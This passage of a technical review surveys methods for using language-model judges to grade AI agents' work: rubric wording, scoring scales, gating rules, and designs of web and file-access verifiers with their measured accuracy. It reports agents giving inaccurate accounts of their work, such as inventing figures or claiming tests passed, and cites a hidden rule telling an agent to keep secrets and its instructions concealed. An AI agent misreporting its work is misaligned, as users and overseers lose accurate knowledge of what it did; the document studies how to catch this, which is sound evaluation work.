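The most direct evidence on agents comes from RuVerBench, a benchmark that *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced to test whether judges apply single criteria correctly. It has 2,458 items, each consisting of an agent's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens, in the other 843. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the evidence for the rest. They had already removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the remaining criteria are probably easier to judge than those in an ordinary rubric.

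Six judges graded the same fifth of the items under default, strict and flexible instructions. The strict version told the judge to pass a criterion only if the agent satisfied it explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version told it to accept any wording or order with the same meaning. The table shows the change in each judge's balanced accuracy on the coding items, in points, compared with the default instructions. Balanced accuracy is averaged over four categories of criterion, and the table lists the judges from strongest to weakest on coding.

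| Judge | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

On the research reports, no change exceeded 4 points. The study concludes that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest did change most on average, but the strongest lost 9.2 points under the strict version, so a capable judge can also be sensitive to the prompt.

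The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on only about 169 items, a fifth of the coding items. If unmet criteria are as common among them as in the full set, about 29 are unmet, and only about 3 of those are in planning, the smallest category. Changing the verdict on one of those 3 would move the overall score by about 4 points. Anyone building a judge should therefore test strict wording on their own labelled runs before adopting it.

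The researchers also read verdicts that leading models got wrong and found two main errors. The first is partial satisfaction, where the judge wrongly passes a response that meets only part of the criterion. In a similar case from the study, hidden instructions told an agent never to reveal secrets and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The criterion was that the agent should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the judge passed the agent because it had kept the key secret. The second error is requirement expansion, where the judge wrongly fails a response for lacking something the criterion does not require, such as a particular phrase or an explanation.

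Strict wording discourages judges from accepting partly met criteria but may encourage them to add requirements, so its effect probably depends on which error a judge already tends to make. That tendency can vary with the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding trajectories, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but more permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in trajectories but was strict about facts and formatting in reports.

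It is safer to address both errors in the criterion itself. For "The new tests take their expected values from the standard", the evaluator could add "Every new test must meet this. The agent does not have to name the standard." The judge then shouldn't pass an agent for one good test among several bad ones, or fail it for a missing citation. It is also worth copying the rules given to RuVerBench's annotators into the judge's instructions: a plan to do something is not evidence that the agent did it, and the absence of a visible violation is not enough for a pass.

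Accuracy alone can hide the effect of wording. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers, which is a simpler job than grading an agent. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, though this is probably too high because most of the reference labels came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts. Accuracy barely changed with the amount of detail in the prompt, but detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that were false passes by 28.9 percentage points. That difference would matter to a team that trains an agent on the runs a judge passes.

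### Evidence from other kinds of text

RuVerBench is unusual in testing wording on agents' work. Most studies of wording use summaries, essays or chatbot answers, which are much shorter than agent trajectories. So their results are useful for deciding what to check in an agent judge, but not for predicting how large the effects will be.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained small classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers being graded. The classifiers beat chance on roughly 43,000 criteria for medical conversations and 2,500 for research queries, and some scored above 0.8 even after a correction for unequal numbers of passes and fails. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because most answers will fail a criterion that demands an obscure detail, so its text would predict a perfect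 judge's verdicts too.

The study's second experiment is more worrying. For each of 493 criteria, the researchers had a model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and some of the generated answers and reversed criteria may have been faulty, so these rates are weak evidence about current leading judges. Evaluators can easily repeat the test for an agent rubric by preparing, for each criterion, one run that meets it and one that does not. They can then rewrite any criterion on which the judge gives both runs the same verdict.

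Another common check is to have several judges grade the same work and treat disagreement as a sign that a criterion is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a model could use this disagreement to repair a rubric without human labels. Five judges from three companies graded news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

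On the summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. With the control edits, it was 0.572. But the judges' rank correlation with experts barely changed (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither the judges' agreement with one another nor their agreement with experts changed enough to meet the study's criteria.

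The likely reason is that a rewrite commits every judge to one reading of a vague clause, and disagreement among judges doesn't show which reading people intended. Suppose five judges disagree about whether the date parser must accept the compact form, 2026W496. If a model rewrote the criterion to require that form, all five would agree, but they would wrongly fail patches that follow the evaluator's decision to leave it out. Disagreement makes unclear criteria easy to find, but a person who knows the intent has to resolve them.

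Han and Kim also found that a judge can mishandle a negatively worded criterion. One medical criterion passes an answer only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a test answer made up entirely of such questions, it correctly explained that the answer should fail but recorded the criterion as met. Evaluators can reduce this risk by wording criteria positively, so that "yes" always means good work. For example, "Every changed file was necessary" is safer than "The patch does not change unnecessary files".

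### Fixing the interpretation in advance

A judge that reinterprets a broad rubric for each run may apply a different standard each time. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a method in which a model converts the human rubric once into a checklist with score anchors and rules about evidence. The evaluator reuses this version unchanged for every text. The judge grades each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which the system checks against the text. A final step uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scoring scale.

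Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on student essays, summaries and sentences generated from data, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models as judges. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On one set of essays, GPT-4o mini reached 0.46 when it scored directly from the rubric and 0.71 with RULERS. Applying only the final score conversion from RULERS to the direct scores raised agreement to 0.54, so about two thirds of the gain came from the fixed checklist and the evidence rules. On summaries, RULERS reached 0.40 and the converted direct scores reached 0.37, a difference within the sampling error.

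Removing either the fixed checklist or the evidence rules lowered agreement on the essays to about 0.68, but the standard errors were above 0.04, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Agreement stayed fairly stable when the researchers paraphrased the source rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. If a fixed interpretation is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake on every text.

The method has not been tested comparably on agents, but the evidence check should suit them because a log records commands and their output exactly. A judge of the date-parser run could copy the line showing that tests passed, and a script could confirm that the line is in the log. This would catch invented evidence, but it would not show that the evidence supports the verdict, because "42 passed" may refer to one test file rather than the full suite.

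### Yes/no criteria and graded scales

A yes/no criterion doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. If the date-parser agent writes three tests and copies the expected date from the parser's output in only one, it gets the same fail as an agent that copied it in all three. A graded scale can separate the two, but people and judges then have to agree on where each grade begins.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on a course for engineers, recommends yes/no verdicts for this reason. It argues that annotators differ over whether something is a 3 or a 4, that they retreat to the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions, and that changes in an average rating take more data to detect. To measure gradual progress, it suggests splitting a quality into several yes/no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts is present.

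*ResearchRubrics* (2025) offers some support from reports written by research agents. Judges' agreement with people, measured as macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The study concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad. But part of the drop occurs because random guessing scores lower with three grades. If all grades are equally common, it scores about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. On that assumption, the judges got about 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement with two grades and 32% with three. Two grades still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

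A judge grading a yes/no criterion still has to decide whether partial fulfilment counts as a yes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges and a panel of experts graded research plans on yes/no criteria. When the experts found a criterion unmet, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but when the experts found it met, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. According to the study, the judges may have been harsher than the experts on partly met criteria. A yes/no criterion therefore needs a stated threshold, such as "every new test" or "at least one new test".

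Graded scales have a further weakness, which is that the numbers themselves can influence the judge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of scales but kept the descriptions, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They then converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, a score of s becomes 6 − s) and compared them with the originals. Because judges also vary between identical runs, they subtracted that variation:

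reversal effect = agreement between two ordinary passes − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed pass

When Gemma-4-31B graded summaries twice on the ordinary scale, its two grades matched 97.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 80.8% when the second pass used the reversed scale, a drop of 16.9 points. For GPT-5.4 the drop was about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks of summaries and chatbot answers, agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than the study's 2-point tolerance in 30.

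The result shows that judges don't rely on the descriptions alone. It doesn't show how inaccurate ordinary scores are, because few evaluators would make 1 the best grade and the measure counts a one-point change as heavily as a four-point change. For most judges, the effect was larger for a summary's coherence and relevance than for its consistency with the source, which suggests that criteria a judge can check against a record are more robust. Averaging the scores from the two directions raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but the gains were 0.04 or less in rank correlation, at twice the cost. Kim and colleagues did not test yes/no verdicts.

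Studies disagree on the best range for a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people more closely on a scale of 0 to 5 than on 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and found slightly smaller errors on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on 1 to 7. People used every scale in the first study but only 1 to 7 in the second, which may explain part of the conflict. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points out of 7. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shift when the grades appear in a different order or are letters instead of numbers. An evaluator who has checked a judge with one layout should therefore keep that layout, or repeat the check after changing it.

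Anchors, which describe what each score means, make a graded scale more dependable. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges agreed well with people only when given both score descriptions and reference answers. For coding agents, Shi and colleagues had annotators score the same work independently, then revised the anchors and repeated the exercise until the annotators largely agreed, before finalizing the rubric and writing the judge's instructions. This order makes sense because a judge is unlikely to be able to apply a distinction that people cannot apply consistently.

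Good anchors describe something the judge can observe. The table shows two versions for the tests in the date-parser task.

| Grade | Vague anchor | Observable anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good tests | Every new test takes its expected date from the standard or the request |
| 1 | Adequate tests | At least one new test does, and at least one does not |
| 0 | Poor tests | No new test does, or the patch has no new tests |

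Yes/no grades are the better default for agent rubrics. A third grade is worth adding when the middle case would change a decision and the evaluator can describe it precisely. For example, if the evaluator would reject a patch over a single copied date, a middle grade only gives people and LLM judges more to disagree about.

### "Not applicable" and "cannot tell"

A judge can mark a criterion "not applicable" when its condition did not arise. The judge may also need a "cannot tell" option for when a criterion applies but there isn't enough evidence to grade it.

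Missing evidence can be the agent's fault or the evaluator's. Suppose the date-parser agent reports that the full test suite passed. If the log is complete and contains no such test run, the agent fails the criterion on accurate reporting. If the recording software cut the log short, the judge cannot tell whether the tests ran. Shi and colleagues have their judge record missing evidence and separate failures of the evaluation from defects in the artifact. RuVerBench's annotators similarly marked a criterion as unmet when the record did not establish it, but flagged the item if the context they needed was missing.

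The evaluator should not quietly convert "cannot tell" into a pass or a fail. If a patch has earned 6 of 10 points and the judge cannot grade a 1-point criterion, the patch's score is between 6 and 7. A person needs to review the patch only if that difference affects the decision. The instructions can require the judge to name the missing evidence, so that it doesn't use "cannot tell" to avoid hard cases.

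The people who produce the human reference labels need the same options as the judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which used chatbot conversations and other text, annotators for one dataset had no way to abstain. A judge abstained on eight answers in that dataset, and six of them had the highest human grade, meaning that they contained all the relevant facts and no errors. The labels don't show whether the judge was wrong to abstain or the annotators passed answers they could not fully check.

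### Combining the grades

Once the judge has graded each criterion, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the grades into a total. The date-parser rubric, for example, gives 3 points to each of its two must-haves (correct week dates and existing formats that still work), 2 points to tests, 1 to scope and 1 to reporting.

Patch A breaks existing formats but meets every other criterion, so it scores 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. Patch B meets only the two must-haves and scores 3 + 3 = 6. A weighted sum therefore ranks A higher, whereas a rule that puts the must-haves first ranks B higher because, with A, dates that users already rely on would no longer parse after they upgrade.

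Larger weights on the must-haves can produce the second result. If each must-have is worth w points and the optional criteria still total 4, A scores w + 4 and B scores 2w, so B wins only if w is more than 4. With 3 points per must-have, A still wins 7 to 6, even though the must-haves look dominant. In general, a weighted sum is guaranteed to put must-haves first only if each one outweighs all the optional criteria combined.

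| Rule | Patch A | Patch B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Weighted sum with 5 points per must-have | 9/14 = 0.64 | 10/14 = 0.71 | B |
| Gate: zero if a must-have fails | 0 | 0.60 | B |
| Cap of 0.6 if a must-have fails | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Cap of 0.5 if a must-have fails | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| All-or-nothing | Fail | Fail | Neither |

A reasonable-looking cap can easily be too high. It guarantees that must-haves come first only if it is lower than their share of the total weight, which is 0.6 here.

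Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine these rules in a benchmark of 100 coding tasks:

- if any gate fails, the score is 0;
- if a blocker (a must-have with a cap) fails, the score is the smaller of the weighted sum and the cap;
- otherwise, the score is the weighted sum.

One of their gates requires leaving the project's own tests untouched, because a maintainer would not trade that for anything else. Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs, and gates set the scores of 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, the leading model's average would have been 3.7 points higher, but the ranking of the seven models would not have changed. The rules therefore matter more for judging a particular patch than for ranking models on this benchmark.

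*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses gates to stop agents from earning points for superficial resemblance. In a machining task, the agent earns nothing for the shape of the part unless the cutting path avoids collisions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a softer version that caps the total at the lowest score on any critical check. With yes/no criteria, this cap is the same as a gate, but with graded criteria, a half-met critical check limits the total to half.

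All-or-nothing scoring is easy to understand, and hamel.dev recommends it as a headline figure, with the pass rate for each check underneath. The guide warns that a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 in a composite score can look like progress when nobody knows what improved for users. But all-or-nothing scoring discards most of the information on hard tasks. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' results, the four weakest models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit they scored 32% to 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

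Requiring a run to pass every criterion compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a run has met, and these errors are independent, a perfect run has a 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, probability of passing a five-criterion rubric. With ten criteria, the probability is about 0.60. Gates have the same problem, since one false fail removes the whole score. They are safest on criteria that a script can check. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, model judges control only 0.85% of the total weight.

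Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, code should apply it to the judge's separate grades. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested judges that applied a rule themselves. They told six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off, which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the instructions required the model to declare the comparison undecided and prohibited a majority vote. The models were right about every pair without such a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer was better on more criteria, so the choice matched the prohibited majority vote.

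Models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a priority that the evaluator never stated. When GPT-6.1-sol compared written answers to short arithmetic and conversion problems under a rubric with no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 cases where criteria conflicted. A judge asked for an overall verdict on patches A and B would likewise have to choose between working formats and good tests on the evaluator's behalf, unless the rubric ranks them.

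For the date parser, a sensible rule is to use the two must-haves, which scripts can check, as a gate and to report the other 4 points separately. Patch A then fails the gate but scores 4 out of 4 on the rest, while patch B passes the gate and scores 0 out of 4. A maintainer would probably send both back, patch A to fix its handling of the old formats and patch B to replace its tests, remove the stray edits and correct its report.

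## Giving the judge its evidence and running it

A judge can apply a clear rubric only if it can see the evidence for each criterion. To grade the rice errand, it needs to know whether organic rice was in stock and what was in the cart after the last change. In a run of fifty screenshots, perhaps two show this. The evaluator has to choose what to give the judge and whether to let it open files or run programs. The evaluator then chooses which model to use, how many criteria to put in each call and how many times to repeat each judgment.

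### The agent's own account

An agent's closing message is weak evidence of success, even though it is the quickest account of a run to read, because the agent can be wrong about what it did. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and presented a list that included cars in Wisconsin and California. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent opened a paper that reported a 2.8% improvement on an image-captioning measure and told the user the improvement was 6.2%.

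Such errors are common. Across three web benchmarks, Rosset and colleagues' judge found 0.4 to 0.5 invented or contradicted claims per run when GPT-5 was the agent, and 0.8 to 1.1 when the agent was Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. The judge made these counts, so they include its own mistakes.

Hiding the message from the judge creates a different problem, because the message is often what the user asked for. In another of their runs, the agent had to list the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps available on a transport authority's site. It reached the right page and read the names, but never gave them to the user. A judge that saw only the screenshots and actions could easily pass this run.

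The judge should therefore receive the message as a set of claims to check. It also needs a rule for claims the other evidence does not settle. The table gives the rules Rosset and colleagues use.

| What the screenshots show | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the claim | The agent reports that there is no booking system, but a booking calendar is visible | Fail |
| No basis for the claim | The agent gives a price that appears on no page | Fail |
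| Too little to support the claim | The agent names the top hockey team in a conference after checking one of its two divisions | Fail |
| No sign of something that need not exist | No page has a booking button, and the agent reports that online booking is unavailable | Pass |
| Support that the agent did not mention | The agent gives a correct answer without a reason, and the screenshots confirm it | Pass |

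### Three designs for web runs

*WebVoyager* (2024), which introduced a web agent and 643 tasks on 15 sites, describes the simplest of the three designs. The judge, originally GPT-4V, makes one call:

1. It receives the task, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them. It does not receive the list of actions.
2. It compares the answer and the screenshots with the task.
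3. It explains its reasoning and returns "success" or "not success".

More screenshots made this judge more accurate. On 300 tasks, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.51) when given only the last screenshot, 81.3% (0.62) with the last three, and 85.3% (0.70) with all of them. The agents could take at most 15 steps, so even the full set of screenshots was small.

The judge's prompt has a serious weakness in how it handles claims the screenshots don't support. It tells the judge to trust a screenshot that contradicts the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" when the answer includes something the screenshots don't mention. An agent shopping for rice could report that organic rice was out of stock without ever looking for it, and the judge would have to accept this. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still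 uses this design, giving GPT-4o the last 15 screenshots and the final response.

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. It works in three stages:

1. A model lists the key points stated in the task. A word such as "cheapest" becomes a requirement to sort the results.
2. The model describes each screenshot in a separate call and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
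3. The model receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer, partly because of the false claims and partly because some agents don't produce one. This suits tasks that end on a particular page better than tasks that ask for information. WebJudge's last prompt has strict rules about filters. If the user asks for products between $25 and $200 and the agent filters for $0 to $200, the run fails. An evaluator who borrows the prompt for other tasks should check that users would care about these rules.

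The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues chooses screenshots separately for each criterion:

1. It writes the rubric from the task and gives the run a first score from the agent's text and actions alone.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, from 0 to 10, with one call per screenshot.
3. For each criterion, it keeps the most relevant screenshots, up to a limit such as five. If two tie, the later one takes precedence because it is more likely to reflect the current state of the site.
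4. It extracts the evidence from the chosen screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply and corrects any assumption in the rubric that the site disproved.
5. It scores the rubric again with this evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
6. It looks for side effects and gives the outcome verdict.

The first score, given without images, is meant to catch invented claims. A judge that can see the screenshots may use them to support a claim the agent made without any basis, and a difference between the two scores shows which claims to examine. The second score, given with images, can catch small errors. In one run, the judge deducted a point at this stage because the agent had copied "Cardon" as "Caron".

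The table shows invented relevance scores for a rice errand with 22 screenshots. The last four all show delivery times.

| Screenshot | Stock check | Choice of product | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: search results for organic rice | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 9: organic rice, out of stock | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 14: ordinary rice, 1 kg | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 15: cart with two bags | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 18: cart with one bag | 0 | 5 | 10 |
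| 22: delivery times | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a limit of two screenshots per criterion, the judge checks the stock on screenshots 9 and 4, the choice on 14 and 18, and the cart on 18 and 15. It can see that the agent first added two bags and then corrected the quantity. A judge that received only the last three screenshots would see nothing relevant. A single ranking of all the screenshots would also find this evidence, but in a longer run, a dozen similar screenshots of the cart could displace the one stock notice.

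The three designs require very different numbers of model calls. The figures in the last row are for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

| | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The task itself | Key points from the task | Weighted rubric |
| Screenshots | All, or the last few | The most relevant to the task | The most relevant to each criterion |
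| Actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final answer | Yes | No | Yes, as claims to check |
| Model calls | 1 | 49 | 65 |

Most of the calls in the two larger designs assess single screenshots, which a small model can do. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for this step, so a larger model makes only two calls per run. With the small model, the judge agreed with people on 87.0% of runs, compared with 85.7% when o4-mini made every call.

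### How the three designs compare

Rosset and colleagues ran all three judges on human-labelled runs by Fara-7B, 140 on WebTailBench and 106 on Online-Mind2Web. The table gives the results for outcome labels.

| Judge | Kappa (140 runs) | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Kappa (106 runs) | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
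| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa and the fewest false passes on both sets, but it rejected almost a third of the good runs. Switching the older designs to GPT-5.2 cut their false passes but raised their false fails. On the 140 runs, the stronger model lowered WebJudge's kappa from 0.44 to 0.33.

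The Universal Verifier's designers ran this comparison, and several details favour their system. They developed it on the same 140 runs, and the annotators followed the guidelines behind its scoring, which the other judges never received. For the 106 runs, people settled their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. Its kappa against their earlier labels was only 0.39, and it failed 62% of the runs they had first passed. The near-zero false-pass rate is also less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that people failed 59 of the 140 runs, and a judge with a true false-pass rate of 5% would have about a one in twenty chance of passing none of them.

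Each judge has also agreed with people most often in its own designers' study. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in its original test, at most 78.7% in the study by Xue and colleagues, and 67% and 48% on Rosset and colleagues' two sets. WebJudge's agreement fell from 85.7% in its designers' study to 72% and 64% in Rosset and colleagues' study. Some of the drop probably reflects longer runs, different agents and different standards of success, but nobody should expect a published agreement rate to hold for their own runs.

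The design still seems to matter. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on the older judges' original models, using the 140 development runs. With GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge. With o4-mini, it was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But its false-pass rate with GPT-4o was 0.36, so the low rate in the table also depends on the stronger model.

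WebJudge has done well in at least one later check by another team. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a version built on Qwen3.5-27B against human labels for 150 runs. The judge agreed with the labels on 129 runs, with 7 false passes and 14 false fails. The study reports 4.7% "false positives", but this is 7 out of all 150 runs, so the share of failed runs that the judge passed must be higher.

The choice of judge can change an agent's published success rate more than a new version of the agent would. On about 600 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. People did not label these runs, so the true rates are unknown.

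### Reading, extracting or opening the work

For software and files, the evaluator can give the judge the trajectory, text extracted from the artifact, or the artifact itself with tools to open and run it. Suppose the date-parser agent runs the full test suite successfully and then makes one last edit that breaks the old formats. A judge that reads the trajectory may see the passing test run and not notice that the edit came later. A judge that reads only the final code has to work out whether it is correct without running it. A judge that can run the tests will see them fail. But the judge can't score the criterion about copied test dates without the trajectory, so to score the whole rubric it needs both the trajectory and an artifact it can run.

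Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared four judges that examine an agent's work in different ways:

- AutoRubric reads the full trajectory, including the results of tool calls, but cannot open the files. It makes a separate call for each criterion.
- Archipelago finds the files that changed, extracts their contents and grades each criterion from this text in a separate call.
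- Agent-as-a-Judge, the system built by Zhuge and colleagues, follows a planned sequence of steps to locate and read files.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent with a terminal and a file editor. It works where the original agent worked and decides what to open or run for each criterion.

Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, so it cannot alter the files it grades.

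The test data consisted of two sets, neither of which included software or web tasks. One had 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks, in which agents produced spreadsheets, slides and documents. The other had 396 criteria for 24 personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the human reference labels. The costs are for grading the whole productivity set once with Gemini 3 Flash.

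| Judge | Errors, banking | Errors, productivity | Cost, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Extracted text worked almost as well as opening the files when the agent's output was documents. It worked badly on the productivity tasks, where the judge often had to check whether the agent had sent a message or created an event. The trajectory records such actions, which probably explains why AutoRubric came close to Gandalf on those tasks at less than a fifth of the cost.

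The cost advantage reversed on the banking tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf graded the set for $9.81 and Archipelago for $46.73. Their F1 scores were similar, at 0.864 and 0.852, with an unmet criterion as the positive case. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 for $49.46 and Archipelago scored 0.765 for $144.64. A single task cost $189 when AutoRubric ran with GPT-5.4, because it resent about 357,000 tokens for every criterion, so Dücker and colleagues stopped testing that combination.

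Even with access to the files, Gandalf was wrong on 16.1% of the banking criteria about visual style and 15.4% of those that required tracing a value from one file or sheet to another. AutoRubric did slightly better on the tracing criteria without opening any files. Agent-as-a-Judge could also read files but came last on banking, although it had done well on coding projects in its original test. Dücker and colleagues suggest that its file-reading tools are poorly suited to the formulas and layout in office files.

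Neither access to the original agent's data services nor a page of written advice on banking conventions measurably changed Gandalf's F1. The advice made the judge stricter, so it found more faults but also raised more false alarms. The agents had usually saved the data they retrieved, and many criteria stated the expected value, so both kinds of help may matter more when this information is missing.

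Gandalf's designers produced these results with one run per task, and the productivity data are not public. The results support giving a judge access to the original files, but the exact margins may not hold for code.

### Reading the code or using the application

For a web application, the judge can read the source code or click through the running program. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested both. They collected 654 pairs of applications that models had written for the same request, and experts decided which was better or declared a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of pairs when it compared the two applications side by side, while a person reached 84.6%. When judges graded each application separately and compared the scores afterwards, their agreement was about 8 percentage points lower on average.

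The judges relied mainly on the code. GPT-4.1's agreement was 69.6% when given only the code, 60.6% when given only a screenshot and 70.3% when given both. The screenshot included only the opening page, so it could not show what happened after a click.

Li and colleagues also built an interactive judge from a planner that wrote tests, an agent that carried them out in a browser, and a model that summarised the results. It agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs, about the same as the 60.9% for GPT-4.1 when that model used the code and a screenshot to grade each application separately. Errors accumulated from one stage to the next. Some tests were too vague, others rejected harmless variations, and the browser agent sometimes misread the page.

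A second experiment measured the two kinds of error separately. In each of its 502 cases, the judges had to decide whether an application could perform a particular task. The table shows the study's precision, recall and accuracy figures for the judges, along with false-pass rates calculated from them.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 43% |
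| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% | 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the application | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% | 19% |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were equally accurate but made opposite errors. GPT-4.1, which read the code, often found a function that looked right and assumed it worked. UI-TARS-1.5, which used the application in a browser, often failed to complete a task that the application supported and reported the failure as the application's fault. Such failures have probably become less common since 2025 as agents have improved at using computers, but they won't disappear. A judge that cannot complete a test should answer "cannot tell".

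Combining the two methods raised agreement only slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The combination accepted an interactive feature if either judge passed it, so it kept the false passes of both. An evaluator more worried about false passes could require both judges to pass a feature, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing the judge model

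The best available model can read a coding trajectory about as reliably as a trained person. On RuVerBench's coding items, which exclude ambiguous criteria, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 89.4. The original annotators, who serve as the human reference, averaged 90.5 against the final labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports scores of 84 to 87 for the next three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

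A model with a good overall score can still be weak on the criteria that matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 87.8 on planning criteria but 72.1 on tool-use criteria. Evaluators should therefore use their own rubric to compare models, and report results separately for the most heavily weighted criteria.

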